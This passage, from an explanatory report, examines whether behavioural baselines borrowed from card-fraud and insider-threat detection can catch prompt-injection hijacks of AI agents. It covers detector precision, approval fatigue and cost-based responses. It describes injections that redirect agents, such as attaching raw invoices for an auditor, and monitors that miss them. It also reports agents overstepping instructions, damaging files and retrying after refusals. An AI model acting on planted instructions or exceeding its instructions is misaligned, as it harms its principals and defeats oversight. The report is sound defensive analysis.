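Even with an AUROC of 0.879, the detector would raise about 203 alarms in 1,000 sessions, of which only 15 would be real. If one session in 1,000 contained a hijack, its precision would fall from 7.6% to 0.4%.

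Precision depends as much on the kind of legitimate session as on the rarity of attacks. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions and 39% of the hard negatives. Its precision would be 11.7% if all the legitimate sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if all of them were hard negatives. A baseline would also have hard negatives, such as the email to a new accountant, and a test that left them out would overstate its precision.

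The detector given the full text did almost perfectly because the program that generated *AgentDrift* had used a different template for each kind of session. A detector could tell the sessions apart by their templates without learning anything about hijacking. The token "2026", for instance, appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions and under 5% of the attacked ones.

### Unfamiliar tools and a second benchmark

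Agents acquire new tools all the time, so Abbasi and colleagues also hid some tool names in the test sessions to mimic unfamiliar tools. Of the three detectors that used behavioural features, the one that also used the sequence of tools did best when every name was visible. When about half the tool calls were unfamiliar, adding tool counts to the behavioural features no longer helped. When every name was hidden, the ranking reversed. Behavioural features alone still had an AUROC of 0.830, while adding tool counts gave 0.787 and adding the sequence gave 0.674. The sequence detector's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%.

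The cause was that the sequence detector had a single code for "unknown tool" that never appeared in the training sessions, so its effect on the score was arbitrary. Abbasi and colleagues retrained the detector with a fifth of the tool names hidden at random, and its false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7%. Its AUROC still fell to 0.794, because knowing which tool an agent used helps detection.

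A baseline could cause false alarms when an agent gets a new tool, because the first use of any tool is unusual by definition. If a software update adds a tool to everybody's agent, a detector that scores each principal's tool use might raise thousands of alarms on the same day. Comparing each agent's actions with those of other principals' agents would help.

Thresholds also failed on new kinds of work. After training on four of *AgentDrift*'s five domains (email, banking, web, coding and medical), the detector that used tool counts flagged between 50% and 72% of legitimate sessions in the fifth. Resetting its threshold on 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain lowered this to between 22% and 31%. The same kind of reset cut the sequence detector's detection rate to between 12% and 27%. Adjusting a threshold can limit alarms to a number a team can handle, but it can't make the detector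 better at ranking hijacks above legitimate work.

In the last test, Abbasi and colleagues ran the detectors trained on *AgentDrift* on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of five language models. None did better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same designs reached between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, so the task was learnable. AgentDojo also has shortcuts, which partly explain the difference. Five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of its hijacked runs and in none of the legitimate ones. But the two benchmarks also differ in their tools, tasks and definition of a successful attack, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

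AlignmentCheck, from Meta's security toolkit LlamaFirewall, did carry over, reaching an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo without having been trained on either benchmark. It is a request check that shows a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and asks whether the latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. It never reads the emails or pages that could contain an injection. Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so the score may somewhat overstate how well it carries over.

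A detector that ranks hijacked runs above legitimate ones can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Using an open Llama model, AlignmentCheck caught 90% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs but also flagged 17% of the legitimate ones. At a 2% attack rate, that gives a precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) of under 10%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the false-positive rate on AgentDojo fell to 3.8% and precision rose to 32%, but on *AgentDrift* it flagged 31% of legitimate sessions and precision was 5%. Abbasi and colleagues advise security teams to check any threshold on their own traffic before trusting the alarms.

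### Choosing a response by its cost

A detector with low precision can still be usable if not every alarm requires an analyst or shuts down the agent. The software around the agent can allow the action, ask the principal to confirm it, or block it. It can also restrict the agent, for example by saving an email as a draft or limiting it to known recipients, or allow the action and send the trace to someone for review afterwards.

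Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard rule for decisions of this kind: choose the option with the lowest expected cost. For each response, that cost is

p × (cost if the action is a hijack) + (1 − p) × (cost if it is legitimate)

where p is the probability that the action is a hijack, given everything the detector knows. If the software treats all alarms alike, p is simply the precision.

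The figures below are invented. They are for an email that would do $1,000 of damage if a hijacker made the agent send it. They assume that the principal recognises half of the hijacks when asked, and that each question costs 50 cents of the principal's time. The last column uses the 0.9% precision calculated above.

| Response | Cost if hijack | Cost if legitimate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
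| Allow | $1,000 | $0 | $9.00 |
| Ask | $500.50 | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| Restrict to a draft | $50 | $6 | $6.40 |
| Block | $0 | $20 | $19.82 |
| Allow and review afterwards | $705 | $5 | $11.30 |

When an email raises an alarm, asking about it costs less than allowing it, even though 111 of every 112 such emails are legitimate. Blocking it costs the most. When an email raises no alarm, the chance of a hijack is about 0.001%, so allowing it costs a cent on average, while asking about it costs 50 cents. The detector is useful because it identifies the few emails worth asking about.

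With these costs, the software should allow the email if p is below 0.1%, ask if p is between 0.1% and 1.2%, save a draft if p is between 1.2% and about 22%, and block the email if p is higher. Reviewing afterwards is never the best choice here because nobody can recall a leaked file. It would work better for actions the principal can undo, such as moving files between folders. *CATWAY* (2026) derives a similar rule for robots, which execute, ask about or refuse an instruction according to two thresholds set by the costs.

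The threshold also falls as the potential damage rises. A question would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.01% if the potential damage were $10,000, but at $50 the probability would have to be 2%. Fraud researchers apply the same reasoning to bank transfers, calculating a separate threshold for each payment from the amount at risk. An agent's detector could likewise let an odd calendar entry through but trigger a question about an equally odd payment.

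The weak point is p, the probability that the tax-file email is a hijack. The email's 11.2 bits measure how rare such an email is for this principal, but p also depends on how often hijackers send such emails and on the base rate, which nobody knows, so a developer would have to guess. In the example, asking has the lowest expected loss over a twelvefold range of p, so a rough guess might be good enough for choosing between mild responses, though it would be a less reliable basis for blocking.

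### Step-up checks and false declines

Banks and websites rely heavily on step-up checks, in the middle of this range, where they ask for extra confirmation only when a payment or login looks risky. European payment rules that took effect in 2019 require two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone, for most online card payments. Payment firms may skip this step if a real-time analysis finds the payment low-risk and, among other conditions, detects no abnormal spending or behaviour. A firm with less fraud may exempt larger payments, up to €500 if its fraud rate is no higher than 0.01%.

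In 2019, Google published results on the extra challenges it sets when a login looks suspicious. A prompt on the user's own phone stopped 99% of bulk phishing attacks and 90% of targeted ones, and a code sent by text message stopped 96% and 76% respectively. But in one experiment, 38% of users did not have access to their phone when challenged.

These results don't carry over directly to agent hijacking. A step-up check at login stops a stranger with a stolen password, but during a hijack the real principal is present and would pass. A fingerprint or text-message code can't show whether they asked for this action, so the principal has to read what the agent is about to do and notice that it is wrong.

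Refusing a legitimate payment, which the industry calls a false decline, is more expensive than checking it. The shop may lose the sale, and the customer may switch to another card. Most estimates of the total come from companies with a commercial interest in the problem, such as the consultancy Javelin Strategy & Research, which sells its research to the payments industry. Javelin put wrongly declined American card purchases at $118 billion a year in 2015, compared with $9 billion of card fraud. The $118 billion overstates the loss, since many declined customers pay another way, but it helps explain why issuers don't block everything that looks odd. For an agent, the equivalent is a task that fails, perhaps hours after the principal stopped watching.

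### Making false alarms cheap

Blocking an action need not disrupt the work much if the agent can recover without help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the riskier tool calls of the company's coding agent. When the classifier blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the job. After a false alarm, the agent usually needs only one retry. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user to step in.

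The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, which leans towards blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. A slower stage then reasons about only the flagged actions, which cut the overall false-positive rate to 0.4% but also caused the classifier to miss more dangerous actions. The miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rates because the alternative for many users was to run the agent with no checks at all.

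In the email example, suppose that blocking a legitimate action costs $1 of retrying instead of $20. Even if 99 in 100 alarms are false, blocking then has an expected cost of 99 cents per alarm, well below the $5 for asking, so the detector would still be usable. Blocking also beats allowing whenever p is above 0.1%. This works only where the agent has another way to do the job. A coding agent that can't publish a report on a public site can save it somewhere private, but if the principal wants a tax return sent to a new accountant, every alternative fails and blocking becomes expensive.

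A hijacked agent can also try again after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. The limits on repeated refusals in Anthropic's system partly address this.

Another low-effort response to an alarm is to gather more evidence before interrupting anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a person whose time is limited. The agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits if answering takes little of the person's time, but search longer first if answering takes a lot. A baseline alarm could similarly trigger a request check before it reaches the principal. Precision would rise from 0.9% to about 4.5% if the check's errors were independent of the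 baseline's and it caught 90% of hijacked actions while flagging 17% of legitimate ones, the rates AlignmentCheck achieved on whole AgentDojo sessions. Together, the baseline and the check would catch 81% of hijacks, compared with 90% for the baseline alone, and raise about one-sixth as many false alarms.

Some interruptions save time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that spaces confirmations through a long task by weighing the time each one takes against the time lost when a mistake goes unnoticed. In a test with 48 people, tasks with these intermediate confirmations took 13.5% less time than tasks checked only at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The agents made mistakes but were not under attack, so the experiment shows how interruptions affect task time but gives little evidence about whether people would spot a hijack.

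### When people stop reading the prompts

Asking the principal is worthwhile only if their answer helps distinguish hijacks from legitimate actions. In the email example the principal caught half of the hijacks, and there is good evidence that people often do worse. After many harmless requests, people approve the next one without reading it, a problem usually called approval fatigue.

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic classifier blocked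 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers knew that the code wasn't their own, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. The decline within sessions is harder to explain away, and it matters a good deal for the cost of asking. A question pays for itself only if

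p × (share of hijacks the principal catches) × (damage) > (cost of the question)

Suppose each question costs 50 cents, p is 0.9%, and a hijack does $1,000 of damage. A principal who catches half of the hijacks then saves an average of $4.50 per question. The saving falls to $1.22 if the principal catches 13.6% of hijacks, and to 45 cents, less than the question costs, if the principal catches 5%. In that last case, the software would do better to ask less often or respond to alarms in another way.

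People also switch prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and traced 105 of them partly to the user's role as reviewer. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

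*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which fewer prompts did not make people more careful. The 113 participants, from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action and let through 40% of the unrequested ones. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

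Selection explains part of the gap, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the corresponding prompts. But the group with rules also blocked less overall, even counting the actions that its rules stopped automatically. Some of the seven actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and no attacker was involved. Still, the result suggests cutting the number of prompts isn't enough if each remaining prompt is as easy to approve without checking as before.

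The information in an approval prompt makes a clearer difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 people to judge 12 requests each, half of them attacks. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and an injection makes it copy the raw invoices into the attachment. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. Participants who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 43% among those shown the exact arguments of the tool call, 32.5% among those also shown the user's original instructions and a log of events, and 24% among those told the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

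Most of that improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence prompt and the log contained the same facts, and the difference in their results could be due to chance. People took about 33 seconds to answer the fuller prompt, instead of 16. If the question in the email example cost twice as much but raised the share of hijacks caught from 45% to 76%, the expected cost of asking would still fall from $5.45 to about $3.20. The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the people tested met an attack in every second request and so had reason to stay alert.

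A warning also has to be easy to check. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with compromised agents without telling them the study was about security. Only 8.6% of those who saw a fixed security notice sensed that anything was wrong, compared with 25% of those who received alerts that interrupted their work. The interrupting alerts raised the share from 6% to 40% in a cover letter task, where people could check the letter at a glance, but only from 9% to 15% in an email task, where checking took more effort. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, and some said the alerts had reassured them.

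An advantage of a baseline alarm is that it can show the principal exactly what is unusual. If the alarm reads "Your agent wants to send last year's tax return to an address it has never used. You asked it to summarise your inbox", the principal can judge it in a few seconds without opening a log. The monitoring software has to write that message from its own record of the tool call, as Hossain and colleagues' system does, because a hijacked agent could describe the email as a routine reply.

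Human attention is still a problem when the check moves to the end of the job. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident after running generic checks that could not have revealed them. Someone reviewing a day of an agent's emails would face the same difficulty unless the alarms identified the few worth opening.

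## How well baselines have detected fraud and account misuse

The case for giving agents a behavioural baseline relies heavily on card issuers' success in detecting fraud. People cite three measures of that success: fraud losses as a share of spending, the share of attempted fraud that banks stop, and the detection and false-positive rates of a given detector. Losses can be low because few thieves try, and a bank can stop most attempted fraud while also refusing thousands of honest customers. Only a detector's detection and false-positive rates measure how well it separates fraud from ordinary spending, and banks rarely publish them.

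### Losses as a share of spending

The British loss figures below come from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which draws on data from the country's banks and card companies. The European figure comes from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the European Union's banking regulator (EBA) and the euro area's central bank (ECB). The American figures come from the Federal Reserve Board's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* (December 2025).

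| Cards | Fraud per 10,000 spent | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, all payment cards | £5.70 (2025) | £8.40 (2016) |
| European Economic Area, all payment cards | €3.30 (2024) | – |
| United States, debit and prepaid cards from large issuers | $17.63 (2023) | $7.80 (2011) |

The three figures cover different cards and years, so the trends are more informative than small differences between the figures. British losses fell by about a third as a share of spending, while American losses more than doubled. Large issuers in both countries scored payments against customers' histories throughout, so the loss rate must depend heavily on other things.

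It also depends on whose losses one counts. American issuers bore 60% of debit card fraud losses in 2011 but only 28% in 2023. Their losses therefore rose only from about $4.70 to $5.00 per $10,000, while merchants and cardholders bore nearly all of the increase. An issuer looking only at its own losses could have concluded that its defences were holding steady.

Britain's loss rate fell between 2016 and 2025 even though confirmed cases of card fraud roughly doubled, from 1.8 million to 3.8 million. It fell because spending grew and the typical fraud got smaller. Thieves using stolen card details for remote purchases took an average of £300 per case in 2016 and £132 in 2025. UK Finance credits one-time passcodes and stronger identity checks with reducing that average.

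### The share of attempted fraud that banks stop

British banks stopped £1.68 billion of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70% of the total by value. This excludes authorised scams, in which the genuine customer makes the payment. For cards alone, the share was 69%, up from 61% in 2016.

Roughly half of the fall in the British loss rate between 2016 and 2025 came from less attempted fraud relative to spending, and half from banks stopping a larger share of it, assuming that they counted prevented fraud in the same way throughout. Attempted card fraud, meaning losses plus the fraud that banks prevented, fell from about £22 to £18 per £10,000 spent. If banks had stopped the same share in 2025 as in 2016, losses would have been about £7.10 per £10,000 instead of £5.70.

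That second half is an achievement, but it isn't a detection rate. It measures money instead of cases, so a bank that stops one £5,000 payment and misses 40 payments of £50 has stopped 71% of the value but only 2% of the frauds. It also combines the effects of every control a bank has. And it doesn't measure false alarms, since a bank could reach 70% while refusing one legitimate payment in a thousand or one in ten.

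### Controls that need no baseline

Some of the fall in the overall loss rate is clearly due to technology that doesn't track customers' habits. A card's chip is harder to copy than its magnetic stripe, and British losses to counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. That accounts for about a sixth of the overall fall. Lower losses on remote purchases account for about two-thirds, but the effect of behavioural detection on those losses is much harder to separate from that of stronger identity checks.

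Banks also share information about stolen cards. UK Finance's intelligence unit returned 2.8 million compromised card numbers to issuers in 2025, and an issuer can cancel or watch those cards before any suspicious purchase.

Comparisons between countries suggest the same thing. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed calculated in 2026 that fraud on in-person card payments in the European Economic Area was 0.7 basis points in 2023, or 70 cents per €10,000. On American debit cards it was 14.2 basis points over networks such as Visa and Mastercard, about 20 times as much. Better baselines at European banks are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The rate was 5.1 basis points on the American networks that traditionally required a PIN, and many of the same issuers and customers use both kinds of network. The PIN probably explains part of the gap between the American networks, although they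 may also carry different kinds of purchases.

The American card industry moved to chip cards in 2015, but in-person fraud on networks like Visa and Mastercard kept rising until 2021, and counterfeit cards still cost 8 basis points in 2023.

Strong authentication, the European requirement for two independent proofs of identity, is also associated with lower fraud in card payments. The EBA and ECB found that card payments within the European Economic Area had twice the fraud rate when firms did not apply it. For payments to merchants whose payment firm was outside the area, the rate was three times as high by value. But among bank transfers, the authenticated ones had more fraud. The EBA and ECB attribute this to banks applying the check to larger and riskier transfers and waiving it for safe ones, such as those between a customer's own accounts. Similar selection could also distort the card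 comparison.

The closest thing to an official result for behavioural analysis is the fraud rate on remote card payments that skip this check because an analysis of the payer's behaviour and known fraud scenarios found the risk low. In 2023, fraud made up about 0.10% of the value of these payments. Hayashi's figure for all remote card payments in the area that year is 0.103%.

The analysis therefore let customers skip an identity check without raising fraud above the average for remote payments. In the same year, charges initiated by merchants, which also go without the check, had a fraud rate of about 0.15%. By late 2024, the rate for payments that skipped the check after risk analysis had dropped to 0.08%. This result is useful but modest, since one would expect fraud to be far below average if the analysis were very good at picking out safe payments. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters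 may target commonly used exemptions, which would push the rate up.

### Detectors tested on real card payments

Evidence of how well detectors work comes from research on individual systems, and there isn't much of it. Carminati, Polino and colleagues, whose study of an Italian bank appears below, note that privacy rules keep payment data away from researchers and that vendors keep their methods secret. Evidence on newer technology is also scarce. In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) examined 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. None gave clear figures for the time or cost of a decision, or showed whether the model's stated probabilities matched the actual frequency of fraud. Gabani says public evidence is thin partly because publishing details could help adversaries.

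*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, is one of the more realistic studies. They worked with a payment processor and used more than 75 million online card payments, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent. The detector's inputs included summaries of each card's past use, such as average spending.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues mainly criticised earlier research for measuring the wrong thing. Investigators can contact only a limited number of cardholders each day, so it matters little how a detector ranks the millions of payments that nobody will look at. The researchers therefore ranked cards by risk each day and measured what share of the top 100 had really suffered fraud, which is precision at a fixed workload. They counted cards instead of payments because one phone call settles all the suspicious payments on a card.

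A high score on this measure means that investigators spend their time well, but they may miss most of the fraud. If thieves use 300 stolen cards in a day, a perfect list of 100 still misses 200.

The classifiers in the study also needed a steady supply of confirmed frauds, which banks learn about at different speeds. Investigators' calls give quick labels for the cards with the highest scores. Most other frauds come to light days or weeks later, when a customer disputes a charge. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that training one classifier on the quick labels and another on the delayed ones, then combining their scores, generally gave better precision than training a single classifier on everything. In a single classifier, the much larger set of delayed labels would outweigh the quick ones, which are few and concern unusual cases.

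In *Solving the False Positives Problem in Fraud Prediction Using Automated Feature Engineering*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2018) cite an estimate that only one in five payments the industry flags as fraud is fraudulent. To reduce these false alarms, they used software that automatically generated 237 features for each payment, over 100 of which described the card's past behaviour. A classifier then learned from labelled examples which combinations of features indicated fraud.

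Wedge and colleagues tested the classifier on 1.85 million unseen payments from a large multinational bank. It produced about 133,000 false positives, 54% fewer than the 289,000 from the bank's existing system. They estimated the saving at €190,000. The benefit was similar when they recalculated the historical features only once a week, which fits Visa's later experience with weekly updates.

This is good evidence that detailed histories help detect real fraud, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the new system replaced the old one entirely. The 133,000 false positives were still about 7% of the payments in the test, which would be too high a rate for an agent that stopped to ask about each one.

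*Feature Engineering Strategies for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Bahnsen, Aouada and colleagues (2016), comes closer to isolating the effect of one piece of personal history. They calculated the hours at which each customer normally shops, treating the clock as a circle so that 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. count as close together. Adding this to several detectors that already used other features increased the money saved by an average of 13% on real data from a European card processor.

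### A model per customer against a model for the whole bank

The most direct test of individual baselines used BankSealer, the Italian system described earlier. *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) compared the original system, which keeps a profile for each customer, with a second version built to score every transfer against one profile of the whole bank.

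The researchers trained both versions on seven months of genuine transfers and tested them on the following month. The data contained no known frauds, so the bank's experts designed some. In the first type, a thief steals a customer's login details and sends €10,000 to €50,000 to a new account. In the second, malicious software in the customer's browser diverts a payment of the same size. In the third, a thief makes a small payment every day for a month. The researchers added enough frauds to make up 1% of the total, looked at the top 1% of the ranking, and averaged the results of 30 runs.

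The table shows the percentage of frauds that each version placed in the top 1%. The middle column includes customers with too little history for a good profile.

| Fraud | Profile per customer | Including customers with little history | One profile for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login, foreign connection and recipient | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Stolen login, domestic connection and recipient | 91% | 79% | 77% |
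| Diverted payment, foreign recipient | 81% | 69% | 77% |
| Diverted payment, domestic recipient | 45% | 30% | 18% |
| Daily payments of €50–100, domestic recipient | 37% | 35% | 7% |

Individual profiles help detect fraud when it would look normal for many customers. For example, they caught two and a half times as many frauds involving large domestic transfers from the customer's own computer. They add almost nothing when the fraud would be unusual for almost anyone, such as a large transfer abroad from a foreign connection.

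The diverted payment is also the fraud most like an agent hijacking, because the real customer has logged in, the payment comes from the usual machine, and the fraud happens within ten minutes of a genuine transfer. The detector missed more than half of the domestic cases, even though it used an individual profile and the sums were very large.

A further check compared each customer's running totals, such as the amount sent and the number of payments in a day, with that customer's usual level. This raised the detection rate for the small daily payments from 37% to 68%, because the payments were individually unremarkable but added up to an unusual month. The check could not help customers with little history, because their totals vary too much to set a sensible limit.

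The middle column shows that, for payments diverted to a foreign account, the bank-wide profile did better than individual profiles when customers with little history were included. Carminati and colleagues suggest using the bank-wide profile as a lightweight fallback for these customers.

In this test, the number of transfers reviewed equals the number of frauds, so precision is always the same as the detection rate. For diverted domestic payments, precision was 45%, meaning slightly more than half of the alarms were false. If frauds made up 0.1% of transfers instead of 1%, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 7%. The frauds were also invented, though expertly, and always went to an account the customer had never paid. None imitated the victim's habits, which would have made them harder to detect. Carminati and colleagues tested that case separately.

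### Strangers at a Unix terminal

Payments have few features, whereas an agent can call dozens of tools in any order. The closest older parallel to the agent case is research on whether a record of the commands a person normally types is enough to detect a masquerader, someone else using that person's account.

Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) created the standard test in *Computer Intrusion*. They recorded 15,000 commands from each of 70 users of the Unix operating system and chose 50 of them as victims. Each victim's first 5,000 commands served as a clean baseline. They divided each victim's remaining 10,000 commands into blocks of 100, then replaced 231 of the 5,000 blocks across all victims with commands from the other 20 users.

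They compared six methods, and other researchers later tried many more on the same data. *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines* (Maxion and Townsend, 2002) reported the best-known improvement, which used a naive Bayes classifier. The classifier compares how often the account's owner uses each command with how often other people do, and combines the evidence as though the commands were independent.

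| Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Which command follows which (Bayes one-step Markov) | 69.3% | 6.7% |
| Longer command sequences (hybrid Markov) | 49.3% | 3.2% |
| Commands new to the user or rare among all users | 39.4% | 1.4% |
| How well the block compresses alongside the user's history | 34.2% | 5.0% |
| Naive Bayes, fixed baseline | 66.2% | 4.6% |
| Naive Bayes, updated baseline | 61.5% | 1.3% |

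Updating the baseline with blocks that looked genuine cut false alarms by more than two-thirds and lowered detection by only about five points. People's habits had evidently changed over the period, and a fixed baseline led to those changes being flagged as suspicious.

A false-positive rate of 1.3% means one false alarm for about every 7,700 commands the real user types. In the test, where strangers produced 4.6% of the blocks, about 70% of the best method's alarms would be real. If strangers produced one block in 1,000, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be real.

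The test was harder than real life in one respect, because the strangers were doing their own ordinary work and the detector had to recognise a different person's habits without any malicious behaviour to help. It was easier in another, because a masquerader usually filled the whole block, giving the detector 100 commands to judge. A single planted command among 99 genuine ones would hardly change the score of any method that adds up evidence over the block.

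The recordings also kept only the names of the commands, so copying a holiday photo looked the same as copying the payroll. In *Masquerade Detection Using Enriched Command Lines*, Maxion (2003) used recordings that included options and file names and reached a detection rate of 82%, with only a small increase in false alarms. This is encouraging for agents, because their traces normally record the arguments of each tool call. It also suggests that a baseline built only from tool names would lose much of the useful information.

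### Insider threats and hijacked work accounts

Companies now apply similar ideas to their own staff, under names such as user behaviour analytics. Vendors make large claims for these products, but few independent results exist. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a project that produced one of the best documented results.

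The database held about 5.5 million recorded actions a day from about 5,500 employees of a real company. A separate team inserted traces of invented insider attacks without telling the researchers what the attacks were. The researchers calculated more than 100 features for each employee and compared them with the employee's own past behaviour, with groups of peers and with descriptions of suspected attacks.

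Their best AUROC, the chance of ranking an attack above legitimate activity, was 0.979. Among the 50 most suspicious user-days (one person's activity on one day), attacks were up to 65 times as common as in the data overall. If one user-day in 1,000 contained an attack, a factor of 65 would put about three real attacks among the 50. An analyst could work through such a list, but software that blocked the employee in all 50 cases would be wrong about 47 times.

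These were also the best results from many combinations of method and attack. A security team doesn't know in advance which method will work best against the next attack, so its results would probably be worse.

Detection can work better when attackers do something distinctive. In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) analysed 113 million emails from 92 organisations to find criminals who were using hijacked employee email accounts to trick other people. Their classifier found hundreds of real attacks, with fewer than four false alarms per million emails.

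That false-positive rate, below 0.0004%, is easily low enough for detecting rare attacks. One of the classifier's features used the sender's history, measuring how closely the recipients matched those the sender had written to before. But the classifier also looked for wording typical of phishing and for links to unusual websites. The attackers needed a link and a persuasive message, which they often sent to many people, so their emails showed several signs of an attack at once. An email that sends one file to one new address shows far fewer.

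Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed security practitioners for *99% False Positives*, and found that many of the alarms that staff dismiss are technically correct. The unusual activity did take place, but it had an ordinary explanation, such as an administrator running a new script. Measuring unusualness more accurately wouldn't remove these alarms, and staff would still need to know why the activity happened.

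### Personal history and known fraud patterns

Successful detectors nearly always combine a customer's history with examples of earlier fraud, which makes it difficult to say how much each contributes. In the signature-based system that Cahill and colleagues designed for phone companies, records of known fraud affect both the score of each call and the customer's signature. The signature divides call lengths into ranges, and the designers choose the boundaries to balance separating customers' calls from fraudulent ones against describing each customer accurately.

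Each account has its own signature of normal use, but fraud records are pooled into one signature for each type of crime, such as cloning or calling-card fraud. One thief often attacks many accounts, so records from the first victims help protect the rest. Individual baselines alone don't share this information between accounts.

Labels from analysts can greatly improve detection. *AI²* (Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that looks for attacks in an online platform's logs. The system first ranked activity by how unusual it was, without labels. Analysts then labelled the top-ranked cases, and a classifier learned from those labels. On 3.6 billion log lines, the combined system caught about three times as many attacks as the ranking alone and produced less than a fifth of the false positives. The ranking compared users with one another rather than with their own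 pasts, so an individual baseline might have done better than this ranking. Still, most of the unusual activity was harmless, and analysts had to teach the system which kinds mattered.

Card issuers get this teaching almost free from customers who dispute payments, and their detectors can relearn continually as thieves change their methods.

Solid evidence also shows that an account's own history helps detect fraud. In Fawcett and Provost's phone-cloning study, most of the saving came from knowing each account's average usage. Card and merchant histories improved Visa's models, even though the models had already learned from many labelled cases of fraud.

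None of these studies tests the same real frauds with personal history alone, fraud labels alone, both, and neither. Wedge and colleagues changed the whole system at once, and BankSealer's comparison used invented frauds. How much personal history and labels each contribute therefore remains uncertain, and probably varies with the type of fraud. Personal history seems to matter most when an action is normal for the population but odd for one person, while labels seem to matter most when many odd actions are harmless.

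BankSealer is better evidence of what a baseline can do without labels, because it learned only from genuine transfers. However, the bank's analysts would have had to review 1% of all transfers to achieve its detection rates.

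## How agent hijacking differs from card fraud

Card issuers can detect fraud partly because the thief is a different person from the cardholder, usually using a different device in a different place. A hijacked agent runs on its usual servers with its usual credentials, for a principal who logged in legitimately. Some of the issuers' best evidence is therefore missing, although agents also leave some evidence that cardholders don't.

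### Signals that stop working

Suppose a bank's check for unfamiliar devices flags 60% of account takeovers and 2% of genuine sessions. A flag then multiplies the odds of a takeover by 30 (60 ÷ 2). In a hijacked agent session, the device is the principal's own, so the check flags about 2% of these sessions, the same rate as for genuine ones. A flag therefore leaves the odds of a hijacking unchanged.

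Location and typing rhythm can show that a stranger has logged in to the agent, but not that the agent has obeyed a planted instruction. The problem is worse for online shops, which have long treated a visit from an automated browser in a data centre as a sign of fraud. Honest and hijacked agents now both visit this way.

The remaining evidence is what the agent did, to whom, and what it had read beforehand. Banks are in much the same position with authorised scams, where a deceived customer makes the payment on their own phone and passes every identity check. A hijacked agent resembles the deceived customer because it has the authority to act and uses it for the attacker.

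| Evidence | Stolen card | Authorised scam | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device and location | Often unfamiliar | Familiar | Familiar |
| Recipient | Often new | Often new | Often new |
| What the person wanted | Unknown to the bank | Whatever the customer tells the bank | Recorded in the request |
| Who could confirm the action | The cardholder | A customer who believes the scammer | A principal who has usually not been deceived |

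The last row favours agents. Scam victims often insist on paying even after a warning, whereas the principal of a hijacked agent has usually never seen the attacker's message and has no reason to defend the action. However, the experiments on approval prompts showed that it is difficult to get the principal to read the question.

### How large the scam problem is

British losses to authorised scams have grown while losses to unauthorised fraud have fallen. The annual figures below come from UK Finance, and the 2026 figures come from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

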